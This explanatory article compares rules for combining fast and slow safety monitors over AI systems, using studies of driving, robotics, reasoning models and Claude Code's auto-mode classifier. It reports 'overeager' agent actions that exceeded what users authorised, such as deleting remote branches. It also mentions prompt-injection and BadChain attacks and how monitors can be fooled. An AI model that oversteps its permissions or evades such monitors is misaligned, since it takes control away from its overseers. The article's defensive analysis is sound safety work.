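# When a fast monitor may override a slower model's verdict

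## What a priority rule has to decide

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it runs. A monitor reads what the system observes or is about to do, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. Based on the verdict, other software either lets the planned action through or stops the system and substitutes a fallback, such as braking to a halt or refusing a request. Some AI systems that drive cars, control robots or run commands on a computer have two monitors. The fast monitor is a detector that needs little compute and returns its verdict within one step of the system it watches. The slow reasoner is a larger model that reasons before it returns a verdict, usually many steps later.

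A system with two monitors needs a priority rule to turn the verdicts available at a given moment into an action. The rule determines whether the system may act on the fast monitor's alarm before the slow reasoner's verdict arrives (pre-emption), and which verdict counts when the two differ.

### Why run two monitors at different speeds

The clearest current figures for driving come from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), which studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model. The model writes a short rationale ("change lane left") and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. It makes a new plan ten times a second, so a monitor that checks every plan has 100 milliseconds for each. In the study, the monitor had to detect plans in which the path does not perform the stated manoeuvre. Human annotators had labelled 100 plans, 26 as inconsistent and 74 as consistent.

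A monitor's true positive rate is the share of hazardous cases on which it raises an alarm; the rest are misses. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it raises an alarm. The table below, derived from counts published by Yu and colleagues, uses inconsistent plans in place of hazardous cases.

| Monitor | Median time per verdict | True positive rate | False positive rate |
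| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based matcher | 0.002 s | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.10 s | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not measured | 0.81 | 0.05 |

The rule-based matcher looks up phrases from the rationale in a dictionary, sorts the path into a fixed set of manoeuvres using thresholds on speed and curvature, and compares the two lists. It takes about 2 milliseconds and misses nearly two thirds of the inconsistent plans. The other four rows are models that read the rationale alongside the path and its position relative to the lane. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.5-4B generate hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before giving a verdict, and Yu and colleagues attribute most of the delay to that text. At its median speed, a single DeepSeek judge can check only one plan in every 38. Its slowest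 5% of verdicts took more than 12 seconds, so a designer can't assume the delay is fixed.

Jev 1.14 is a decision model, which returns a probability for each possible answer and writes no text. It caught slightly more of the inconsistent plans than DeepSeek did, but it also raised alarms on 30% of the consistent ones, against DeepSeek's 9%. With only 26 inconsistent plans, the difference in misses is noise, but the difference in false alarms looks real. So the main drawback of a fast verdict here is false alarms, unless the fast monitor is as crude as the phrase matcher. If decision models come to raise fewer false alarms, there will be less reason to add a second, slower monitor.

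What counts as fast depends on the system. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) gives typical control periods of 1–10 milliseconds for robot manipulation and 10–100 milliseconds for navigation, so Jev's tenth of a second is borderline for a car and far too slow for a robot arm. Software agents allow more time. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for language models that call tools. The monitor inspects a plan with nine fixed rules, a scan of the arguments and a small statistical risk score, and takes a median of 0.2 milliseconds. On AgentHarm, a test set where harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools, the risk score and the argument scan added nothing to the rules alone. The structure of the plan doesn't show the harmful intent, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that such cases may need an additional safeguard that reads the prompt or the intent.

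Compute use, like delay, is a reason to limit how often the slower model runs. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the company's internal Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons from a written policy, and explains that smaller, faster classifiers choose which content it assesses. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. However, the slower model is not always more accurate. OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the published reasoning model.

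### Blocking and parallel checks

A blocking check must finish before the action runs, while a parallel check runs alongside it. This distinction is older than language models. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the range of designs with a toy requirement that no user may make a transaction before logging in.

In the strictest design, the whole system freezes at every event until the monitor has finished. A milder version freezes only the component that produced the event. An even milder one blocks transactions but lets logins through unchecked for the moment, because a login can never break the requirement by itself. Designers can also set checkpoints where the system waits for a lagging monitor to catch up. In the least strict design, nothing waits. Events go into a buffer, the monitor reads them at its own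 pace, and the offending component may have moved on to its next action before the monitor detects the violation. Cassar and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between control and overhead, and cite experiments that support it.

In the driving example, a 2-millisecond check can block every plan and use only 2% of the time available. If a 3.75-second check blocked every plan, the car would get a new one only about every four seconds, so a slow reasoner in a moving vehicle has to run in parallel or block only at selected moments. The same choice arises in text products, in a milder form. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes an asynchronous mode for its Bedrock guardrails, in which users receive each piece of a response immediately while the check runs in the background, so they may see some unsuitable text before the check catches it.

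### One timeline and three questions

Suppose that the fast monitor needs 0.1 seconds, the slow reasoner needs 10, and the system does not wait for the slow one.

| Time | Event | Fast verdict | Slow verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | Both monitors receive the observation and the planned action | none yet | pending |
| 0.1 s | The fast monitor answers | safe or unsafe | pending |
| between 0.1 and 10 s | The action takes effect, unless something stops it | safe or unsafe | pending |
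| 10 s | The slow reasoner answers | safe or unsafe | safe or unsafe |

Existing systems differ in how they handle the gap between 0.1 and 10 seconds. In *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026), a small model played the video game Doom and called on a large reasoning model when play stalled or confidence dropped. The small model kept answering a request every half-second while the large one worked, so it made about 24 decisions if the large one took 12 seconds. *REINS* (2026), a planner for automated driving, asks a language model for a new rule when it meets a situation that its stored rules do not cover. This takes 1.6 seconds on average, or about eight control steps. In the schedule proposed for deployment, a conservative fallback drives during those steps.

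A priority rule has to decide which verdict wins when the two differ. A rule that favors "the later one" is ambiguous, because the slow verdict arrives later, after more computation, but concerns the observation made at 0 seconds. By the time it arrives, a fast monitor that has kept running at ten verdicts a second has examined a hundred newer observations. A designer can't determine from the timeline whether the slow verdict's better reasoning matters more than the fast verdict's fresher evidence.

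A priority rule also has to decide whether the slow verdict still applies when it arrives. A verdict is stale if it was right about the state it examined but no longer holds when the system uses it. In the driving study, by the time a judge that takes 3.75 seconds has assessed a plan, the car has replaced that plan some 37 times. Yu and colleagues point out, however, that consecutive plans overlap, so checking every one may be unnecessary. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) handles staleness by testing the old decision against new evidence. A language model commits to a forecast of how the traffic will develop, and a fast supervisor checks at every step whether the forecast still fits. If it doesn't, the supervisor switches to a computed fallback and requests a new forecast. A hard safety violation overrides the forecast even if it still fits.

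### Why "pending" is a third value

Programmers often store a verdict as a single bit, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. A verdict that has not arrived must then also be stored as 1 or 0, usually 0, which makes it indistinguishable from a verdict of safe.

HD-Guard, a household-robot monitor, shows where this leads. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HomeSafe-Bench*, designed it with a fast model that labels each video frame green, yellow or red. Red stops the robot. Yellow stands for a possible risk and sends the case to a slower reasoning model. While that model computes, the decision at each moment is

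stop = (fast verdict now is red) OR (slow verdict has arrived and is "hazard").

Until the slow verdict arrives, the right-hand term is false, so the formula yields 0 unless the fast model turns red. Pu and colleagues define 0 as nominal operation. A case that the fast model has marked as doubtful therefore gets the same treatment as one that the slow model has cleared. This is a choice about risk, although the formula makes it look like a technical detail. It may be defensible for a kitchen robot, which would be useless if it stopped at every yellow frame.

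Counting a pending verdict as unsafe is no better as a default, because every action then stops until the slow reasoner finishes, which turns the parallel check into a blocking one. The effect of either default also depends on how the system combines the two verdicts. If it stops only when both monitors raise an alarm, counting pending as safe means that a fast alarm has no effect for ten seconds.

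Some pending verdicts also never arrive. Bailo capped the reasoning of his large models at 4,000 tokens and asked each 600 questions about which command to choose. Qwen3.6 ran out of tokens on 13 questions and Gemma 4 on 199. If a priority rule treats a missing verdict as "safe", a model that fails to answer a third of its cases in effect approves them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already treats a missing verdict differently from an approval or a denial. Users can attach a script that runs before each tool call. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* specifies that the script can deny the call but that "staying silent doesn't approve it"; the call still goes through the normal permission process. The agent's automatic mode can also deny a call when its classifier has produced no verdict. A script may tell the model to retry after a denial based on a verdict, but not after a denial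 made without one.

Formal verification has for years used a third verdict besides "true" and "false". *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) describes a monitor that returns "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the requirement, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) states that a monitor may give a final verdict only if that verdict is certain never to change. A slow reasoner offers no such guarantee. Its "pending" means that a computation is unfinished, and the eventual answer may be wrong. Only the practice of giving "not decided yet" its own symbol carries over.

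With that symbol, the fast monitor has two possible verdicts and the slow reasoner has three, which makes six combinations. Any sensible rule lets the system proceed when both verdicts are safe and stops it when both are unsafe. The dispute is about the other four, especially the case where the fast monitor reports unsafe while the slow verdict is still pending.

### Four rules and an invented example

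Four rules are in contention:

- Under the OR rule, the system stops if either monitor raises an alarm.
- Under the confirmation rule, or AND rule, the system stops only if the slow reasoner agrees with the fast monitor's alarm.
- Under the hold rule, a fast alarm puts the system into a temporary safe state, a hold, until the slow verdict leads either to a stop or to a release, which lifts the hold and resumes the planned action.
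- Under the cost-of-waiting rule, what a fast alarm may do depends on how much harm a delay could cause in the case at hand.

Comparing them requires numbers, and no published system has a full set, so this example uses invented figures chosen for easy arithmetic. One action in 1,000 is hazardous. The fast monitor answers in 0.1 seconds, with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The slow reasoner answers in 10 seconds, with rates of 0.95 and 0.01. Both monitors perform better here than in the driving study.

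Both monitors look good on paper. Now count the fast alarms. The chance that an action is hazardous and sets off the fast monitor is 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.0009. The chance that it is harmless and sets it off anyway is 0.999 × 0.05 = 0.04995. Together that makes 0.05085, or about one action in 20, and the share of these alarms that are real is

0.0009 / 0.05085 ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8%.

In a million actions, the fast monitor would catch 900 of the 1,000 hazards and raise 49,950 false alarms. Harmless actions outnumber hazardous ones 999 to 1, and at that base rate even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than hits. For the same reason, only about 8.7% of the slow reasoner's alarms would be real (0.00095 / 0.01094).

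A fast alarm is still very informative: it raises the probability of a hazard from 0.1% to 1.8%, while a fast "safe" lowers it to about 1 in 9,500. Whether 1.8% justifies a stop depends on how serious the consequences of the stop and the hazard would be, which are not properties of the monitor.

The same arithmetic applies to real monitors. In the driving study, annotators also judged 9 of the 100 plans unsafe. The best monitor there, Claude Opus 5.5 with lane information, flagged 7 of those 9 and 18 of the 91 safe plans, so 28% of its alarms were for unsafe plans. Yu and colleagues attribute the low figure to the rarity of unsafe plans and to the many inconsistencies that do no harm. They also picked the plans for variety, so the 9% doesn't estimate how often the model makes unsafe plans on ordinary roads. If 1 in 1,000 plans were unsafe and the monitor still flagged the same shares of safe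 and unsafe plans, about 0.4% of its alarms would be for unsafe plans.

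## The view that any alarm should stop the system

In the invented example, fewer than 2% of the fast monitor's alarms are real. Under the OR rule, the system stops at every alarm from either the fast monitor or the slow reasoner. The argument for this rule is that missing a real hazard can do permanent harm. A robot can't undo an injury, and a software agent can't restore a database after deleting the only copy. After a needless stop, someone usually looks at the scene and restarts the system. On the example's figures, stopping at a fast alarm does less damage on average than continuing if the hazard would do more than about 55 times as much damage as a needless stop and the stop would prevent it. An injury is easily more than 55 times as bad as a minute's delay, but the comparison changes when needless stops are frequent or dangerous themselves.

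The argument also relies on the monitors catching different hazards. A check on a robot's planned movements can detect jerkiness that hardly shows on video, while a model that watches the video can recognize that the robot is smoothly putting the cup in the wrong place. If each monitor catches hazards that the other can't, a designer should expect only one to raise an alarm when something goes wrong. A "safe" verdict from the other is then weak evidence against the alarm.

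### Fewer misses, more false alarms

Write t₁ and t₂ for the true positive rates of the two monitors and f₁ and f₂ for their false positive rates. Under the OR rule, a hazard gets through only if both monitors miss it. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is the product of the two miss rates:

(1 − t₁)(1 − t₂) = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005.

The combined true positive rate is therefore 0.995. A harmless action goes ahead only if neither monitor raises an alarm, so the combined false positive rate is

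1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.0595.

Per million actions, the four combinations of final verdicts look like this:

| Fast verdict | Slow verdict | Hazards | Harmless actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| unsafe | unsafe | 855 | 500 |
| unsafe | safe | 45 | 49,450 |
| safe | unsafe | 95 | 9,490 |
| safe | safe | 5 | 939,560 |

The OR rule stops the system in the first three rows. It catches 995 of the 1,000 hazards but causes 59,440 needless stops. Adding the slow reasoner's alarms to the fast monitor's catches the 95 hazards in the third row, with about 100 needless stops for each. The ratio is much worse, at about 1,100 needless stops per hazard, in the row where the slow reasoner clears an action that the fast monitor has flagged. That row accounts for five-sixths of the needless stops, so anyone who defends the OR rule on these numbers has to justify stopping there.

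Both products assume independence, and monitors that fail on the same hazards will together miss more than 0.5% of all hazards. However dependent the monitors are, the OR rule never misses more hazards than the better monitor would alone (5% here), and its false positive rate never exceeds the sum of the two separate rates (0.06 here). No rule that lets the system proceed when both verdicts are safe can miss fewer hazards.

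### Stopping at the first alarm

Once one verdict is "unsafe", the outcome under the OR rule is fixed, whatever the other verdict turns out to be. The system has nothing to wait for, so the alarm time is simply the earlier of the two:

T = min(T_fast, T_slow).

In the example, 900 hazards trigger a stop after 0.1 seconds and another 95 after 10 seconds. With the slow reasoner alone, all 950 detected hazards would run for 10 seconds before being stopped. The combined detection rate of 0.995 doesn't distinguish between early and late alarms. If the actions do all their damage within 10 seconds, the OR rule prevents harm from only the 900 hazards that the fast monitor would have stopped anyway, and the slow reasoner adds 9,490 needless stops.

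If the fast verdict is "safe" and the slow one is still pending, it remains undecided whether the action should run. Designers usually let it run, as in the household-robot monitor HD-Guard, whose formula is an OR rule.

The theory of change detection shows, for an idealised case, how much a system loses by reacting to the first alarm instead of weighing all the evidence together. *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection* (Hadjiliadis, Zhang and Poor, 2008) considers N sensors that each receive a separate noisy signal. Each signal starts to drift upward at an unknown time, which may differ from sensor to sensor. Each sensor contacts a central station only once, to raise an alarm, and the station reacts to the first alarm it receives.

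The sensors all use a CUSUM (cumulative sum) detector, which keeps a running score of the evidence that the drift has begun. If ξ_t is the signal at time t and μ the rate of the drift, the score y_t is

u_t = μξ_t − ½μ²t,

y_t = u_t − (lowest value of u so far).

u_t tends to fall before the change and rise after it. The score is u_t minus its lowest value so far, so it never drops below zero, and a long quiet period doesn't slow later detection. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. The mean time to a false alarm is (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1), and the worst-case mean delay after a real change is (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1).

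The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only about linearly, so using several detectors adds little delay. N detectors may produce their first false alarm up to N times sooner than one would, but raising every threshold by about log N restores the old interval and adds about (2/μ²) log N to the delay. Hadjiliadis and colleagues prove that the first-alarm rule's delay exceeds that of the best possible rule by no more than this amount, even if the best rule has access to all the raw signals. With μ = 1, two detectors and one false alarm per million time units, their formulas give a delay of about 25.6 units, and no rule can get below about 24.2.

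The proof assumes independent noise, a drift of the same known size in every signal, signals that behave like Brownian motion (a continuous random walk), and a mean time between false alarms that tends to infinity. Zhang, Rodosthenous and Hadjiliadis (2015), in *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem*, relaxed the first two assumptions. The noise in different signals may be correlated, and the correlation may change over time, as long as no signal's noise is completely determined by the others'. The drifts may differ, and the designer may know only a range for most of them. The first-alarm rule is still asymptotically optimal, which Zhang and colleagues call rather surprising. They also show that with N equal detectors, the mean time to the first false alarm falls by at most a factor of N, whatever the correlation.

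These theorems are only an analogy for a fast monitor paired with a slow reasoner. Their detectors all work at the same speed, and each has a threshold that a designer can raise. A language model that answers "ok" or "failure" has no such threshold, so adding such a model to a fast monitor usually means accepting all of the model's false alarms.

The theorems also concern hazards that may show up in only one signal. If a single change reaches all sensors at once, the station can do just as well by waiting until they all report a high score at the same time. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014) describes such a scheme, which is also asymptotically optimal as false alarms become rare. So the theorems support stopping at the first alarm when each monitor covers hazards that the other can't detect, but they show no special advantage for that rule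 when both monitors respond to the same evidence.

### Sentinel

Sentinel, a failure detector for robots, comes close to a direct test of the OR rule with one fast and one slow monitor. Agia, Sinha and colleagues designed it for robots whose control model has learned from human demonstrations (*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, 2024). The model is a diffusion policy, which generates a sequence of future actions by refining random noise step by step. It plans 16 actions ahead, the robot carries out the first 4 or 8, and the model plans again, so each new plan overlaps with the previous one.

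The fast monitor, called STAC, measures how well successive plans agree where they overlap. Comparing one old plan with one new plan would not work, because a healthy policy may be equally willing to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and two random samples can differ for that reason alone. STAC instead draws a batch of plans at each planning step (32 or 256, depending on the task) and computes a statistical distance D between the old batch and the new one. It then adds up the distances from the start of the run:

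η_t = D(plans 0 and 1) + D(plans 1 and 2) + … up to time t.

The running total picks up slight but persistent jitter that no single comparison would reveal. STAC raises an alarm as soon as η_t exceeds a threshold.

To set the threshold, Agia and colleagues recorded successful runs under familiar conditions, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for the real robot, and took the 95th percentile of the final scores. They needed no examples of failure. Because the score can only rise during a run, a run that crosses the threshold at any point also ends above it. A designer can therefore choose a percentile of the final scores that guarantees that at most a share δ of new successful runs of the same kind will trigger a false alarm. This bound covers a whole run, whereas the rates in the invented example apply to single actions. The bound doesn't hold for successful runs under unfamiliar conditions,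 and it doesn't guarantee that STAC will detect any failures. With n recorded runs, it also can't guarantee a false positive rate below 1/(n + 1), which is about 9% for the real robot.

The slow monitor is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. It receives the video so far at roughly one frame per second, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It is prompted to write and answer its own questions about the scene, analyse the robot's progress and finish with "ok" or "failure". GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to reply. The model runs while the robot moves, and it was called twice per run in the experiments. The robot stops if either monitor raises a warning.

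Agia and colleagues split the work this way because erratic movements can knock things over or hurt someone, so they need a fast detector. A slower detector is enough for a robot that stalls or steadily does the wrong thing. The table gives their results for four sets of tests. The true negative rate, which is 1 minus the false positive rate, is the share of successful runs that finish without an alarm. The last column shows what the OR formulas predict for monitors with independent errors.

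| Test | STAC alone (true positive / true negative) | Video check alone | Either one | Predicted if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close Box, erratic failures | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.77 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 0.998 / 0.855 |
| Close Box, failures to make progress | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.86 | 0.958 / 0.863 |
| Cover Object, failures to make progress | 0.12 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.868 / 0.865 |
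| Push Chair, real robot | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.90 |

In Close Box, two simulated robot arms fold in the lids of a box. STAC already caught nearly all the erratic failures, so the video check could add almost nothing except false alarms. Adding it raised the true positive rate by one point, lowered the true negative rate by seven, and reduced overall accuracy from 0.96 to 0.91. Accuracy counts a needless stop as heavily as a miss, which a defender of the OR rule would reject, but a seven-point loss is still large for a one-point gain.

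The rule did much better on failures to make progress. Across the two simulated tasks, STAC alone detected 44% of these failures and the combination detected 93%, while the false positive rate rose by 7 points. Most of the gain came from Cover Object, where the robots must hide a box under a blanket. When the policy failed there, it usually moved steadily but put the blanket in the wrong place, which STAC cannot detect.

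The combined figures in every row are close to what they would be if the two monitors made errors independently. For erratic failures in Close Box, the combined true negative rate could have ranged from 0.85, if the two monitors never raised a false alarm on the same run, to 0.91, if the video check also flagged every run on which STAC raised a false alarm. Independent errors would give 0.94 × 0.91 = 0.855, and the measured rate was 0.87. That is about what one would hope for when STAC reads only planned actions and the video check reads only camera images. Two models given the same images might well share more of their errors.

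In the real-robot test, a robot tried to push a chair under a table 20 times, succeeding in 10 runs and failing in 10. STAC caught 8 of the failures and the video check caught 9. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm from STAC. This is encouraging, but a true detection rate of around 70% could also produce 10 out of 10.

On the progress failures in Close Box under unfamiliar conditions, STAC raised the alarm an average of 9.1 seconds into the run, the video check after 22.0 seconds, and the combination after 12.2. The combination never warns later than STAC on the same run, but its average is higher because it includes failures that only the video check caught. Agia and colleagues computed these times afterwards from recorded runs, taking the first timestep at which a monitor warned. If these times leave out the 14 seconds that GPT-4o needed to reply, many of the video check's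 warnings in this task would have arrived after the run was over, since the task's videos last only 20 to 30 seconds.

A poor slow monitor can also ruin the combination, because the OR rule lets through no more successful runs than the monitor with more false alarms does. GPT-4o worked well on Close Box, but its true negative rate on Cover Object was 0.05, so it would have stopped the robot in nearly every successful run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the opposite, scoring 0.84 on Cover Object and 0.35 on Close Box. Agia and colleagues used a different model for each task, and if they chose the models based on these same tests, the combined figures are slightly inflated. They partly fixed the problem by taking a majority vote over several prompts, which raised Claude's rate on Cover Object from 0.84 to 0.93 and the combination's from 0.80 to 0.89. These models all date from 2024, and newer ones may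 be more consistent across tasks.

Agia and colleagues give several reasons for choosing the OR rule over something more elaborate. They had no recordings of failures from which to learn how much weight to give each monitor, and weights that suit one set of failures may be wrong for another. A plain OR also makes it clear which monitor caused a stop. The monitors don't have to run in step, so a delayed reply from a cloud server never holds up the fast one. They warn that the rule may, in the worst case, increase the risk of false alarms. Their guarantee covers STAC alone, and they suggest better ways of combining the monitors as future work.

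### Acting on one alarm in 2026

More recently, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) objected in *RC-NF* that checks like Sentinel's video model take several seconds, too long for a timely intervention. Their system takes 86.7 milliseconds per frame on a consumer graphics card, including about 50 for a segmentation model that outlines the relevant objects in the camera image and about 30 for the detector itself. The detector is a normalizing flow, a type of neural network that can compute how probable an observation is. It learns from successful demonstrations how the objects normally move, given the task and the robot's state. The less probable the current movement, the higher the anomaly score, and a score above a threshold triggers an alarm.

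Zhou and colleagues compared it with three large models from 2025, using a prompt adapted from Sentinel's. In the simulated tests, the gripper failed to close, an object slipped out, or the robot carried an object to the wrong compartment. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would score 0.5.

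| Monitor | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RC-NF | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

The wrong compartment is the kind of confident mistake that Sentinel leaves to its slow monitor, but here the fast detector found it while the large models did about as well as chance. This supports the OR rule in that it makes a fast alarm more credible, and so more worth acting on at once. It also weakens the case for a second monitor, since a slow model that detects little of its own mostly adds false alarms. These results call for some caution because Zhou and colleagues designed the benchmark themselves, around deviations in movement that their detector can measure, and the large models worked from small images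 sampled once per second. AUC also doesn't depend on any particular threshold, so a designer can't use the table to estimate how many needless stops to expect.

In demonstrations on a real robot arm, an alarm interrupted the task without confirmation from a second monitor. When someone closed the drawer the robot was about to put a ball in, the robot paused, and a person or a planning model then had to provide a new plan. When the ball ended up back on the table, the arm moved back towards its starting position until the anomaly score was normal again, and the control model then took over. Both responses are mild, so a false alarm would have done little more than delay the task.

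*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to language models that reason in text. It describes a monitor that runs alongside the model and checks its reasoning for errors and signs of manipulation. The monitor treats each passage between blank lines as one step. For every step, a second language model receives the original problem, all the reasoning so far and a list of nine types of error, such as a miscalculation, an endless loop or a drift away from the question. If it flags even one step, the monitor halts the first model mid-reasoning. This rule has the same form as the OR rule, but it combines one monitor's verdicts on successive steps instead of the verdicts of two monitors.

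The best version, which used Gemini 3 Flash, found the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong in 87.11% of 450 flawed chains. It falsely flagged two of 193 correct chains, a false positive rate of 1.04%. That rate is per chain, so it already accounts for the repeated chances of a false alarm in a long chain.

Wang and colleagues then let a monitor interrupt models under attack. BadChain, an attack that plants corrupted worked examples in the prompt, led DeepSeek-V3.2 to a wrong final answer in 78% of attempts without the monitor and in none with it. For a second attack, which puts a false answer into the prompt in advance, the rate fell from 30% to 3%. These figures don't show how many problems were solved, because halting the model prevents a wrong answer without producing a right one. The live tests also used GPT-4o as the monitor, and the 1.04% rate of needless stops is for Gemini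 3 Flash. No such rate has been published for GPT-4o, which found the right step in only 68.67% of the 450 flawed chains.

The effect on running time depended on the attack. Under BadChain, the monitored model took 1.04 times as long as it did without an attack. An attack that traps a model in a loop kept one small model running for more than 428 seconds, and the monitor ended the loop in under 4 seconds. In another case, the looping text contained no blank lines, so the monitor treated the entire loop as a single step and checked it only after it had ended. The check lengthened the run from 41.92 seconds to 50.06.

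## The view that a fast alarm should need confirmation

The confirmation rule counts a fast alarm only if the slow reasoner agrees. In the invented example, this removes the five-sixths of the OR rule's needless stops that come from fast alarms the slow reasoner rejects. The argument for the rule is that about 98% of the fast monitor's alarms are false when only one action in 1,000 is hazardous, and people who face that many false alarms stop reading them or switch the monitor off. The rule detects fewer hazards on paper, but it may prevent more harm in use because people are more likely to read the alarms and leave the monitor on.

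Claude Code, the programming agent, offers some evidence of this. When set to manual approval, it asks permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits. At some point, 62% of users have turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with all prompts off. A permission prompt interrupts people as an alarm does, but its hit rate is even lower because it appears without any monitor having found the action suspicious. The 97% alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. The sessions that start without prompts are better evidence that people get rid of a check that interrupts them too often.

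### How agreement changes the error rates

A hazard leads to a stop only if both monitors flag it, and the same goes for a harmless action. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

true positive rate: t₁t₂ = 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855,

false positive rate: f₁f₂ = 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.

Per million actions, the system stops for 855 of the 1,000 hazards and for about 500 harmless actions, so about 63% of its stops (855 of 1,355) are justified, compared with 1.6% under the OR rule. However, it misses 140 hazards that the OR rule would have caught.

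In 45 of these cases, the fast monitor flags the hazard and the slow reasoner clears it. The two also give these verdicts on 49,450 harmless actions, so 0.09% of the actions in this group are hazardous, slightly less than the 0.1% among actions in general. This is probably the best argument for confirmation, because a system that runs ordinary actions at a risk of 0.1% has no reason to stop these. But the argument applies only after the slow reasoner gives its verdict, and until then the risk is still 1.8%.

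The other 95 hazards get a fast verdict of "safe", although the slow reasoner would have flagged them. About 1% of the actions with that pair of verdicts are hazardous, ten times the average, and the confirmation rule lets them all run. A slow verdict of "unsafe" can't change the outcome without a fast alarm, so designers usually run the slow reasoner only on flagged actions. This cuts its workload by 95% in the example, but it also means the disagreements are never seen. Because a fast verdict of "safe" is final, the combined true positive rate can't exceed the fast monitor's, however good the slow reasoner is.

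The usual remedy is to lower the fast monitor's alarm threshold. Suppose this raises its true positive rate from 0.90 to 0.99 and its false positive rate from 0.05 to 0.20. Acting alone, the monitor would stop a fifth of harmless actions, which would be intolerable. With confirmation, the system catches 94% of hazards and stops 0.2% of harmless actions, and about a third of its stops are justified. Most of the extra false alarms now use computing time and cause a short delay instead of a stop.

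Dependence between the fast monitor and the slow reasoner affects false alarms much more than hits. With the original rates, the combined true positive rate must lie between 0.85 and 0.90 however dependent their verdicts are, but the combined false positive rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.01. At 0.01, the fast monitor has also flagged every action on which the slow reasoner raises a false alarm, so the system makes 9,990 needless stops and the share of stops that are justified drops from 63% to about 8%.

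Confirmation also works badly when the monitors check for different things. In Sentinel's chair-pushing test, the two monitors caught 8 and 9 of the 10 failures and all 10 between them, so both must have caught only 7. Requiring agreement would have avoided one false alarm but missed three failures. In the blanket task, the movement check caught 12% of the failures to make progress, so a confirmation rule could have caught at most 12%. The rule suits a fast monitor that checks for the same problem as the slow reasoner but more broadly, so that it flags nearly everything the slow reasoner would.

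### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode is an alternative to the permission prompts in which a classifier decides whether each action may run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sequence:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text search, run without a check. So do edits to files inside the project directory, which the user can review through version control.
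2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, wait for stage 1. A language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and returns a single token, yes or no to blocking. Its last instruction is to "err on the side of blocking".
3. If stage 1 returns no, the action runs. If it returns yes, stage 2 examines the same input with a different last instruction, which asks for careful reasoning before the decision.
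4. If stage 2 clears the action, it runs. Otherwise the agent receives a denial.

In the version that Anthropic describes, both stages used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the stages share a model and an input, they are more likely to make the same errors. Sharing also reduces the computation needed for the second stage, because the system can reuse almost all of the first stage's processing of the input. Neither stage receives the agent's explanations, since a persuasive one might get a bad action approved. Neither stage receives the results of tool calls either, because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker.

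Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions. The first contains tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second contains real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In one such incident, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. The third contains generated attempts to leak data, many of them obfuscated.

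| | False positives, real traffic (10,000 actions) | Misses, real overeager actions (52) | Misses, synthetic leaks (1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage 2, the reasoning stage, receives only what stage 1 has flagged, so we have to compare the rows to calculate its own performance. It removes about 95% of the false flags (8.5 falls to 0.4), about 11% of the true flags on overeager actions (93.4 falls to 83), and 4% of the true flags on synthetic leaks.

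The figures for overeager actions come from only 52 actions. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to 9 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions. It may be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

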